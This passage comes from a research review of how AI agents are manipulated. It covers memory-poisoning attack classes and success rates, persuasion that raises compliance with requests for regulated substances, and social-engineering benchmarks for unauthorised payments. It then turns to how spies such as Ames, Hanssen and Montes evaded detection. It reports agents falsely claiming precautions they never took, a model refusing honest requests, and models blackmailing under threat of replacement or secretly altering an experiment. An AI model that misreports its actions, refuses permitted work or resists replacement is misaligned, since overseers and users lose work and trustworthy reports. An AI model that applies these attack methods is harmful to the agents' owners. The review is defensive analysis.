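| Explicit command insertion | Outside text tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command insertion | The command takes effect after an ordinary reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repetition makes a false claim seem important enough for the summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
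| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact fits the agent's rule about what to keep | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of past success becomes a model for later tasks | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | The agent builds a hostile step into a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The building firm's case fits policy-conformant fact injection, since nobody told its agent to remember anything. These attacks contain no suspicious command, so filters built to detect prompt injection catch fewer of them. OpenClaw rarely stored the injected facts, while HERMES stored them about two-thirds of the time.

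Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging over the five classes that apply to both systems gives a success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES. The paper attributes the gap to differences in design. HERMES has a looser rule about what to keep and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The paper concludes that agents are easier to poison when they write and retrieve memories more freely to do better on long tasks.

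That conclusion is plausible, but two systems are weak evidence for it because they also differ in other ways. Both ran on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block and told it to treat the contents as untrusted, so the agent did not encounter the text as it would in normal work.

### What happens over many sessions

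*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted instructions for longer. Its 155 series of tasks, some as long as 60 sessions, cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. One tool result contains a hostile instruction, normally in the first task session, and the attacker does nothing after that. The researchers ran the series with five open-source memory systems on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna.

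When all tasks came from a single field, a plain hostile instruction succeeded on between 8% and 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The middle columns below show the results after another model revised the instruction to suit each system. The two columns on the right show results under harder conditions for the attacker, with tasks from all four fields and about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation already in memory.

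| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the record | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once | Tasks affected, long history | Series affected, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

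Graphiti stored the revised instruction in some form every time but retrieved it in less than a third of later sessions. It keeps full accounts of past sessions but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one banking series, the stored account contained the plain version of the instruction word for word, but none of the facts Graphiti returned included it.

These results also undermine the assumption of independent sessions behind the 79% figure. With the plain instruction, 15.3% of later tasks under Letta went wrong. Every series had at least two later sessions, so if sessions were independent, at least 28% of series would have contained an error, but only 16.7% did. The errors were concentrated in fewer series because a record that misled the agent once tended to do so again, while one that had no effect tended to remain ineffective. The 79% figure therefore overstates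 the chance that a given agent will ever misbehave, but understates how often it will do so once it has started.

The false record also multiplied. When an agent retrieves the record and acts on it, the agent stores an account of what it did, which can also contain the hostile instruction. With the revised instructions, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned material retrieved at least one of these later records. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Deleting the original may leave the later records in place.

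Correcting the agent in conversation may not help either. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored a single instruction about which tools to use and then gave agents ordinary tasks. The instruction changed the choice of tool in more than 90% of trials and the order of tool use in 53–69%. Harmless stored records produced no such changes. The instruction still affected agents after more than 30 rounds. When the user told the agent to return to the safe tool, it later went back to the risky one because the instruction was still in memory. These rates are much higher than those in *MemoryDojo*, probably because Xu and colleagues gave each tool a safe and a risky version, so the stored instruction applied to nearly every task.

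### Does the attack survive a full memory?

Many attack studies begin with little or nothing in the agent's memory, but agents in real use soon accumulate memories. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how much this difference matters. They repeated an earlier attack, MINJA, on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and uses one memory for all staff. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends a few graded queries that falsely link one patient's number to another's. If the attack works, a later question about the first patient returns the second patient's data.

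When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and zero, respectively. The researchers conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way.

This test used only one pair of patients and two models that were already old in January 2026, and going from six records to millions is a long extrapolation. But *MemoryDojo* found the same effect on a much larger scale. When the researchers added the long history to otherwise identical tasks, Letta retrieved the planted record in 7.9% of later sessions, down from 55.7%. The agents still wrote the false record about as often as before. A full memory seems to protect its owner by crowding the false record out of the search results.

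How well an agent's other records protect it from a planted one depends on what they are about. Pulipaka and colleagues placed their planted records among 40 to 60 harmless ones, and a search on a related subject still returned the planted record at least 90% of the time. Their harmless records were about the user in general, whereas those in the hospital test included true answers about the same patient, which is probably why they displaced the false one. The building firm's agent had no other information about the stranger, so its other notes, however many there were, would have given little protection.

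The hospital experiment is also a cleaner test of whether agents that retrieve more records are easier to poison, because the researchers changed only the number retrieved per question. When they raised it from three to ten, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 27% on Llama. Retrieving more brings in weaker matches, and the false record was often among them.

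### One planted record or many small steps?

In five of the six sets of experiments described here, the attacker plants hostile content only once. Pulipaka and colleagues use one document per attack, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* uses one hostile payload per test case, Zang and colleagues use one piece of content, Xu and colleagues use one stored instruction, and Yang and colleagues use one tool result. These experiments show how long a single false record lasts, but not whether an outsider can change an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps. Six studies don't cover the whole field, but Yang and colleagues, writing late in 2026, still list repeated poisoning as future work.

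The hospital test is the exception. Doubling the number of graded queries from two to four made no significant difference, so the attacker had little to gain from taking longer. The agent searched its memory by comparing strings of characters, and true records that mentioned only the targeted patient matched more closely than false ones that mentioned that patient and another. An agent that searches by meaning might behave differently.

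Other findings come near to gradual manipulation without quite reaching it:

- Compaction poisoning depends on repetition. Several sources make the same false claim, in the same or different words, and the agent's summary treats the repetition as a sign of importance. This was the most successful way of getting a false record into HERMES.
- Some agents revise their own procedures after each use. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a hostile step that causes no error counts as tested, and later revisions build on it. The attacker acts once, and the agent does the rest gradually.
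- In a benchmark called MemPoison, which Yang and colleagues summarise, filters let through records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together. This is the closest of the three to the building firm's case, since an inspector could look at each record and find nothing wrong.

None of the six tests anything like five weeks of polite correspondence. There is good evidence that agents store plausible falsehoods, retain them, and act on them. It is unknown whether a slow campaign works better than a single document. For now, an attacker may have little reason to run a slow campaign, because a single document succeeded more than half the time against several leading models. That could change if filters improve, because messages without commands are the hardest for a filter to catch.

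### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant records in assistants' memories for commercial gain. In February, Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button whose link also contains an instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to produce.

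These are attempts, and we cannot tell from the number of prompts how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their recommendations. There is still some reason to take them seriously. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to get into memory, and records promoting products influenced later answers more often than any other kind. The people behind the buttons are also marketers rather than spies, which suggests that attempting memory poisoning takes little skill or money.

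The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is harder to classify. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company traces the campaign to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while installing a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security staff detected it and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned much about the engineer and other developers. Binance says the techniques that followed included fake recruitment interviews, malicious downloads and "compromised internal AI tooling". *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (The Korea Herald, 2026) also report that the hackers used an AI tool belonging to the company.

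Binance blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies responsibility. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

The theft is not a proven case of memory poisoning. "Compromised" could mean that the attackers planted false records in the tool's memory, altered its code, or used an employee's stolen login to give it commands. The slow cultivation through fake job interviews that Binance describes targeted its human staff.

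## Do recruiters' methods of persuasion work on models?

Researchers studying whether the kind of cultivation Binance describes would influence an AI agent have started with its individual techniques, such as a compliment, a favour, or a small request before a large one. Robert Cialdini, whose principles Burkett wants case officers to learn, co-authored the largest study.

### Cialdini's principles on three models

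*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven principles of persuasion made models more likely to explain how to make six regulated substances. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all reasoning models, which work through a request in writing before they answer. For each principle, the researchers wrote one version of the request that used it and a control version of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models gave at least part of the forbidden answer in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the conversations that used a principle.

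The table includes a seventh principle that Cialdini added to the original six: unity, the pull of a shared identity such as family.

| Principle | Complied, control version | Complied, with the principle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
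| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Some were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when a question about a steroid came from "your sister" instead of an unknown woman. GPT-5 mini's compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% with the commitment principle.

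The researchers chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss. This makes a shift easy to see, but it means the 35.3% doesn't show how often models give out such information in general, and the experiment doesn't show whether persuasion moves a model that always refuses. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking the principles by these results, because so much depends on the wording. In their reciprocity example, the user offers the model a favour in both versions, and only the effort behind it differs. The 7-point rise is therefore little help in judging whether favours work on models, which a case officer would want to know.

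*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found a bigger effect on an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Half the requests were for an insult. As with the recruiter's request for a telephone directory, a small first request made the next one more likely to succeed: once the model had agreed to a mild insult, its compliance with a harsher one rose from 19% to 100%.

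Persuasion raised compliance by 39 points in the 2025 study and 16 in the 2026 one. The difference may be partly because the first study asked for insults, which are easier to get, but compliance with its drug requests rose just as steeply, from 38.5% to 76.5%, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*. Newer models also detect some of the tactics. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro say in Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, and that they had to make time pressure less conspicuous to avoid detection. The 2026 figures therefore reflect tactics that the researchers had already adapted to the models.

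### Requests for money and passwords

A foreign intelligence service would probably want an agent's files, passwords or payments more than its knowledge of chemistry. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could hand these over. Each agent manages a user's accounts in more than 30 simulated applications, and GPT-5.4 plays an attacker who messages the agent while posing as someone such as the user's mother. The attacker builds trust, introduces a problem and then asks for more and more, in one case starting with $50 for hospital parking and food. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or leaks sensitive information.

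The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers ran them once with persuasion alone and once with prompt injection added, where the attacker's messages also contained direct commands to the agent. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models. The researchers tested GPT-6 only on the Chinese tasks.

| Model | Chinese, persuasion | Chinese, injection added | English, persuasion | English, injection added |
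|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

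In the two GPT-5.4 rows, adding safety instructions to the model's standing prompt cut successful persuasion in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. When the attacker also injected commands, the same instructions reduced the rate only from 68.8% to 45.0%, and in English they made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted better when the attacker added commands, apparently because the commands made the attack easier to recognize. Resisting a plausible story and resisting a planted command seem to be separate abilities, so a good score on one doesn't make the other test unnecessary.

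GPT-5.4's caution also led it to refuse honest requests. In a separate test with honest requests from real contacts, it refused 45%, and 55% with the safety prompt. Training on simulated attacks gave the small model Qwen3-8B a better balance. Its rate under persuasion in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and it still completed 87.5% of the honest requests.

Every model verified less than 32% of the attacker's checkable claims, even though the agents could often have called the relative in question. Without a safety prompt, DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, 31.6% in Chinese, and still fell for three-quarters of the attacks. In the hardest tasks, accomplices answer the agent's calls and confirm the story, so checking can make an agent more confident in a lie.

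He and colleagues conclude that being able to check is the main defence, because attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where relatives could not be reached. But at that level the attacker also knows far more about the user and makes more requests, so any of the three changes could explain the increase.

Some agents also reported precautions they had not taken. In the Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool to do it. GLM-5 did this 187 times, and 221 times with the safety prompt. An owner who relied on the agent's account of an incident could be badly misinformed.

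It is less clear whether gradual escalation itself matters. The researchers describe a recurring failure in which an agent pays a trivial fee and then judges each larger request separately, without adding up the risk. In Chinese, adding blunt commands barely changed how often attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, but the average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891, which suggests that gradual escalation extracts more money. In English, however, adding blunt commands raised losses for five of the ten models and lowered them for the other five. Researchers could test the effect of escalation directly by asking for the large sum at the start, with the same story, and measuring how often the agent pays.

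### Why would persuasion work without human needs?

Meincke and colleagues suggest that two causes could together make models respond to these methods of persuasion. Models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their word. Developers then train them on the judgments of human raters, who reward polite and cooperative answers. The cause may also be more mechanical, since the model's earlier replies remain in the text it is working from and it tends to continue in the same way.

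One result tentatively supports the imitation account. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user mentions a survey of people recommending it, whereas a survey of AIs has no effect. If the effect came only from a tendency to please the user, both surveys should work. Habits learned from human writing might well explain the difference, because that writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following AIs.

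But if models only imitated human text, those trained on broadly similar text would react in similar ways, and they don't. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the Boy Scout's technique of making a large request, accepting a refusal and then asking for less. In the original experiment on people, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan first asked nine models for something large, such as ranking every advertising agency by some failing and calling anyone who disagreed a fool, and then asked for just one name, as an opinion. After refusing the first request, Claude Opus 5 agreed to the second 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when Jordan asked it directly. The technique lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement from 24.7% to 1.7%. Something later in the two models' development must have changed how they use what they learned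 from human text.

There is good evidence that training makes models agreeable. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reviews research finding that human raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs. If general agreeableness explained persuasion, the choice of tactic should hardly matter. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five tactics in simulated emergency-care consultations, and they succeeded between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time, with no significant difference between any two. The rises in the PNAS study varied much more, from 7 to 36 points, although the wording may account for some of that.

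If models tend to continue a pattern, that would explain why commitment was the most effective method. Jordan describes the earlier compliance in the PNAS commitment test as scripted. If so, commitment worked even though the models had not chosen to give the first answer, which is hard to reconcile with anything like a person's wish to be consistent. Pattern continuation would also explain why many of Jordan's models became more likely to refuse again after refusing once. It can't explain the effect of the sister, though, because that effect needs no earlier reply. A friendly exchange also doesn't always set up a helpful pattern. When Jordan began with a harmless factual question, all nine models became less likely to answer the real one.

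*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B. The agent agreed to prepare a factual brief and have it reviewed. Another agent later asked it to release the brief to outsiders, which the user had not approved. The first agent tried to do so in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%), and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) when the other agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason. The agreement was part of the conversation both times, so a pattern left by the agreement can't explain the difference.

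The effect seems to have come from mentioning the agreement. In a further 60 cases with no earlier agreement, the agent tried to release the brief every time, so having agreed to something did not in itself push it towards release. The main comparison is weakened because the version without the appeal asked the agent to consider the proposal on its merits, which may have made the agent more careful. Boots also points out that a tendency to agree with users does not by itself explain obedience to another agent, and that the appeal may have worked simply because it sounded more like an instruction.

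Three experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- Run the same requests on one model before and after its training on human ratings. If the effect is already there before that training, it came from human text.
- Delete the model's earlier reply from the conversation, or replace it with one the model never wrote. If only the text on the page matters, a false reply should work as well as a real one.
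- Change who is supposed to have held a position. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) does this with moral dilemmas, attributing a planted answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. A stronger pull from the model's own supposed answer would favour continuation, and a stronger pull from the user's would favour agreeableness.

If persuasion works by continuing a pattern, a defender should be able to remove its effect by starting a new session, provided nothing carries the pattern over. But a tendency that comes from training will be there in every session.

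### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

The older list of motives applies less well to models than Cialdini's principles do. Some of the agents in SEA had their own allowance, but being paid does nothing for an agent. The nearest counterpart to a bribe is a promised reward on a web page. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards and four other kinds of bait on five web-browsing systems, using GPT-4o by default. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average and more than 80% of the time with some strategies, such as a forged trusted identity. Every task contained some kind of bait, so the average doesn't show how much a promised reward adds. An agent that enters a bank card number to join a prize draw may do so just to complete the form, not because of the prize.

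Of the recruiters' methods, appeals to ideology have the closest counterpart in models, because models do act on goals and objections. Anthropic gave the fictional agent Alex a goal that conflicted with its company's plans, and Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to. No outsider won the model over to a cause in either case, so these results show that models have motives a recruiter might use, but not that anyone can recruit with them. An appeal to solidarity among AIs seems unlikely to work if a survey of AIs doesn't sway models, but that is weak evidence.

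Coercion requires a target with something to lose. The threat of replacement changed how models behaved in Anthropic's blackmail test, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) proposes that flattering users and misbehaving under an existential threat are two strategies within the same relationship. But the blackmailing models acted against the person who threatened them, whereas a coerced spy does what the threatener wants, so the test is not evidence that a threatened model would comply. The building firm's agent also has no obvious counterpart to Ames's fear of exposure.

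Appealing to ego through praise produced a 7-point rise in 2026, down from 22 points in the 2025 study, and models now sometimes recognize the tactic. Nobody has shown an outsider exploiting anything in a model like an officer's bitterness over a missed promotion.

### From one conversation to several months

All these persuasion experiments use single conversations. Most of the PNAS examples are one message long. SEA's attacks can run to about 40 turns, including a phase of building trust before the theft. The experiments do not show that an outsider can build rapport with an agent over months, or that doing so would work better than asking immediately. With a weak model, building rapport may be unnecessary. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that when Llama 3.2-3B gave up a belief, it did so at the first persuasive message 82.5% of the time.

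Rapport with an agent can last from one session to the next only if something preserves it, normally the agent's memory. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes agents for which whatever they write in their memory file becomes a standing instruction in every later session, so a commitment made in one session could carry over to later ones.

No study seems to have tested whether a model's commitment carries over from one conversation to a later one. Xu and colleagues come closest, because their stored preference for a risky tool still took effect after they had cleared the conversation. But the preference began as a direct order, so the test doesn't show that agreeing to a small request makes a model more likely to agree to a larger one months later.

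A proper test would have agents grant a small request in one session and face a larger one in another, without access to the first conversation. Some would have a record of the favour in memory, and others would not. A third group would have a record of a favour they never granted. Since the model's weights don't change between sessions, the favour can affect the second session only through what the agent's system stored, so a false record should work as well as a true one with the same wording. If it does, the agent's actual agreement gives an outsider nothing beyond the record of it, and weeks of friendly correspondence are useful mainly for getting that record written.

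## Why did long-serving spies go unnoticed?

The value of such a record to the outsider who planted it depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed. Some human spies have lasted for many years inside agencies responsible for catching spies. Official inquiries describe what colleagues saw, and what resulted, in the cases of Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence analysis to the Pentagon.

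### Aldrich Ames, 1985–1994

When Ames began selling secrets in April 1985, he ran the CIA branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and still safe. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes how he carried several pounds of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags that June. The documents identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. Ames said he did this unprompted, which is hard to reconcile with Cherkashin's story of coaxing a list out of him. By the end of the year, the CIA's Soviet division had lost more sources than the one traitor it knew about could have betrayed, but Ames kept spying for another eight years.

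Many people noticed warning signs about Aldrich Ames. His colleagues in Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989, all talked about his spending, which one of them called "blatantly excessive". In August 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. A subordinate in Rome searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but told no senior manager. Ames also drank heavily and once left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train, yet he never received an official reprimand in his 31 years at the CIA.

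That November, a colleague who knew that Ames's wife's family was not wealthy reported him to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center. An investigator soon learned of three large cash transactions. He then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over the case, and other leads took priority when he returned. He did not ask the CIA's Office of Security for a new background investigation and polygraph test until December 1990.

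Ames passed a polygraph test in 1986. He took another on 12 April 1991, the day the background investigators finished their work, so the examiner did not have their findings. One co-worker had told them that he would not be surprised if Ames someday turned out to be a spy. Ames reacted to a question about foreign contacts, came back four days later, and passed with a different examiner. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well off, and the investigators put the inquiry on hold.

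By then a joint CIA and FBI team was re-examining the lost cases. It found 198 employees with access to them and picked out 29 for closer attention. It examined the finances of only one of the 29, Ames, because of the colleague's report. In 1992 bank records showed about $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash that could not have come from his salary, and many of the deposits matched his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. The FBI opened its own investigation in 1993, tapped his phone, searched his rubbish and his home, and arrested him on 21 February 1994.

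### Robert Hanssen, 1979–2001

Hanssen started spying in November 1979, three years after he joined the FBI. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), he spied in three periods: 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. He spent most of his career in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, with access to the FBI's most sensitive human sources. He betrayed dozens of them, and at least three died.

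Colleagues saw little to report in his private life. He had six children, attended Mass every day, and did not drink heavily or spend conspicuously. But he was persistently careless with secrets. After he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector in 1987, colleagues informally tried to limit what he could see, but nobody put the breach on file. He later broke into colleagues' computers, and then tried to install password-cracking software on his own computer. He said he needed the software to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences.

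The clearest warning about Hanssen came from his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent. In August 1990, he told superiors that Hanssen's wife had found an unexplained $5,000 in a dresser drawer, according to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*. A supervisor dismissed the report.

Hanssen had few routine checks to pass. In 25 years, the FBI reinvestigated his background once and never asked him to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances. From 1995 he was its liaison officer at the State Department, where for six years nobody supervised him or evaluated his performance. He used an FBI computer there to read thousands of documents that had nothing to do with his work. The system could record his searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation.

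The FBI spent years investigating a CIA employee for spying that Hanssen had done. In late 2000 it received information that identified Hanssen. Press accounts traced the information to a file from inside Russian intelligence. The inspector general's full report is classified largely because it contains information about sources in the case, which fits those accounts. The FBI offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

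### Ana Montes, 1984–2001

Montes was already a spy when she applied to the DIA. She agreed to help Cuban intelligence in December 1984, while working as a paralegal at the Justice Department, and joined the agency the following September. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes her as an outstanding analyst who won awards and became the Pentagon's leading expert on Cuba, with access to some of its most restricted programmes. She spied out of conviction, so a financial inquiry like the one into Ames would probably have found nothing. Bag searches would not have helped either, because she memorised what she read and wrote it down at home.

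Her first background investigation at the DIA, completed in 1986, raised doubts about her honesty. Officials could not agree whether the security office or the personnel office should handle them, and she kept her access. At her reinvestigation in 1991, she admitted giving false information about her past when she applied. A reviewer noted a tendency to "twist the truth" but recommended no further action. She passed a polygraph test around this time, and another reinvestigation in 1996–97 found no concerns.

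That last reinvestigation overlapped with a co-worker's report, made in April 1996, that Montes might be working for Cuba. He pointed to her opposition to American policy, a meeting she had arranged, and her odd behaviour after Cuban fighters shot down two civilian aircraft. A DIA agent interviewed her in November. She first thought the interview was part of the routine reinvestigation, and she relaxed when she learned that it was about the aircraft. Other witnesses supported her answers, and the agent could not substantiate the accusation.

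By 1998 investigators knew that Cuba had a spy in American intelligence, but they thought the person most likely worked at the CIA. The FBI planned to look at the Defense Department too, but had not yet done so when DIA agents learned of the search in 2000 and saw that Montes fitted the profile. They took their evidence to the FBI that October. The FBI watched her for months and wanted to continue, hoping she would lead it to others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA's director refused to wait, and FBI agents arrested her on 21 September. One defence official told the inspector general that they caught her only because they "got lucky".

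Deletions in the published review hide how the search began. On the day of her arrest, the agents told Montes that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given them information implicating her. Interrogators may say such things to get a confession, so the claim suggests but does not prove that there was a source in Havana.

### What exposed them

| | Ames | Hanssen | Montes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first spying to arrest | Almost 9 years | 21 years, with gaps | More than 16 years |
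| Routine checks | Passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and a reinvestigation in 1991 | One reinvestigation, no polygraph test | Passed an entry investigation, two reinvestigations and a polygraph test |
| Report from someone who knew the spy | November 1989 | August 1990 | April 1996 |
| What came of the report | A slow financial inquiry | Nothing | An interview that cleared her |
| What finally identified the spy | Bank deposits that matched meetings | Information received in late 2000 | A match with the profile of an unknown spy |
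| Time from that report to arrest | 4 years 3 months | 10 years 6 months | 5 years 5 months |

Routine vetting did not expose Ames, Hanssen or Montes. A financial inquiry prompted by a colleague's suspicion exposed Ames. A source in the opposing service probably exposed Hanssen and may have started the search that led to Montes. In all three cases, someone who knew the spy had reported a concern years before the arrest, but only the report about Ames led to evidence that anyone could check.

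These cases are famous because vetting failed, so they cannot show how often it works. They leave out people who might have spied as Ames did if a background check had not kept them out of the CIA. Vetting can also leave an agency worse off even when it finds a problem. In 1983, the CIA was training Edward Lee Howard for Moscow and had already told him about several of its sources there when he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination. The CIA dismissed him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he grew more bitter and took what he knew to the KGB.

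### Which causes of delay would affect an AI agent?

Some of the reasons these spies went unnoticed for so long apply only to people. Managers found Ames's drinking embarrassing to discuss, and Hanssen's piety made it seem absurd that he would commit treason. Four other reasons had more to do with how the agencies handled information and would matter even if the insider were an AI agent.

#### Signs in separate offices

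CIA security officers filed two memoranda about Ames's drunkenness in the 1970s, apparently without informing his supervisors. His managers in Mexico City later asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse, but the managers about to give him his counterintelligence post didn't hear about it. The FBI's Washington field office had records of Ames's unreported meetings with the Soviet embassy official. The joint team searched for these records in the files at FBI headquarters and found nothing. Nobody checked the field office's files until well into 1992.

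An organisation running AI agents can easily have the same weakness. In the building firm, the mail system holds the stranger's messages, the agent's memory holds the note about an approved contact, and an activity log shows who received the price list. Different employees or suppliers may manage each record, and none looks alarming by itself. Software can combine such records much faster than the CIA could reconcile paper files, but only if the firm still has them. Investigators looking for the Cuban spy hoped to use travel records for the American base at Guantánamo Bay, but the relevant Air Force command routinely destroyed its records after six months. A firm that kept its agent's logs for 30 days would have lost the first entries about the stranger by the time a five-week deception succeeded.

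#### Trust that grew with service

The Senate committee found that CIA officers who had completed training, a polygraph test and an overseas posting joined a "club" whose members' fitness nobody questioned. *Probe faults FBI for failing to catch spy Robert Hanssen* (Anderson, 2003) lists "an almost blind trust in its own agents" among the FBI's failings. Montes earned her trust with years of excellent work. In 1996 a colleague's accusation against her was also on record, but her good reputation was much easier to verify.

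Owners of AI agents have a similar reason to relax. They may well give an agent access to the accounts after it has answered the mail for six months without trouble. Those six months are fair evidence about the model and its instructions, as long as neither has changed, but much weaker evidence about the agent's memory, which may include an entry from last week. The agent can also come to treat a stranger as familiar because of what is in its memory, as happened at the building firm. The firm may then be trusting an agent because of its good work while that agent trusts a stranger who has sent it friendly messages for a long time, which could make the weakness worse than it was at the CIA.

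#### The wrong suspect

Howard's treachery explained some of the CIA's losses in 1985, which made it harder to see that there was a second spy. A senior official reviewed the cases and attributed each loss to problems specific to that case. Later, investigators spent months looking into whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The KGB encouraged such mistakes by having arrested CIA sources pretend that all was well. In 1988, one of its officers also gave the CIA a false account that blamed careless work for five of the losses.

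Some innocent people also fit the profile of a spy. In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee who had access to some of the lost cases, did badly in polygraph tests, and spent far more than he earned. The money was his spouse's inheritance, but the inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the losses. Ames, too, told colleagues that his money came from his wife's family. In a related search among 90 employees of one CIA office, an investigator found ten suspects and complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. In the hunts for both Hanssen and Montes, investigators initially made the mistake of deciding that the spy probably worked at the CIA.

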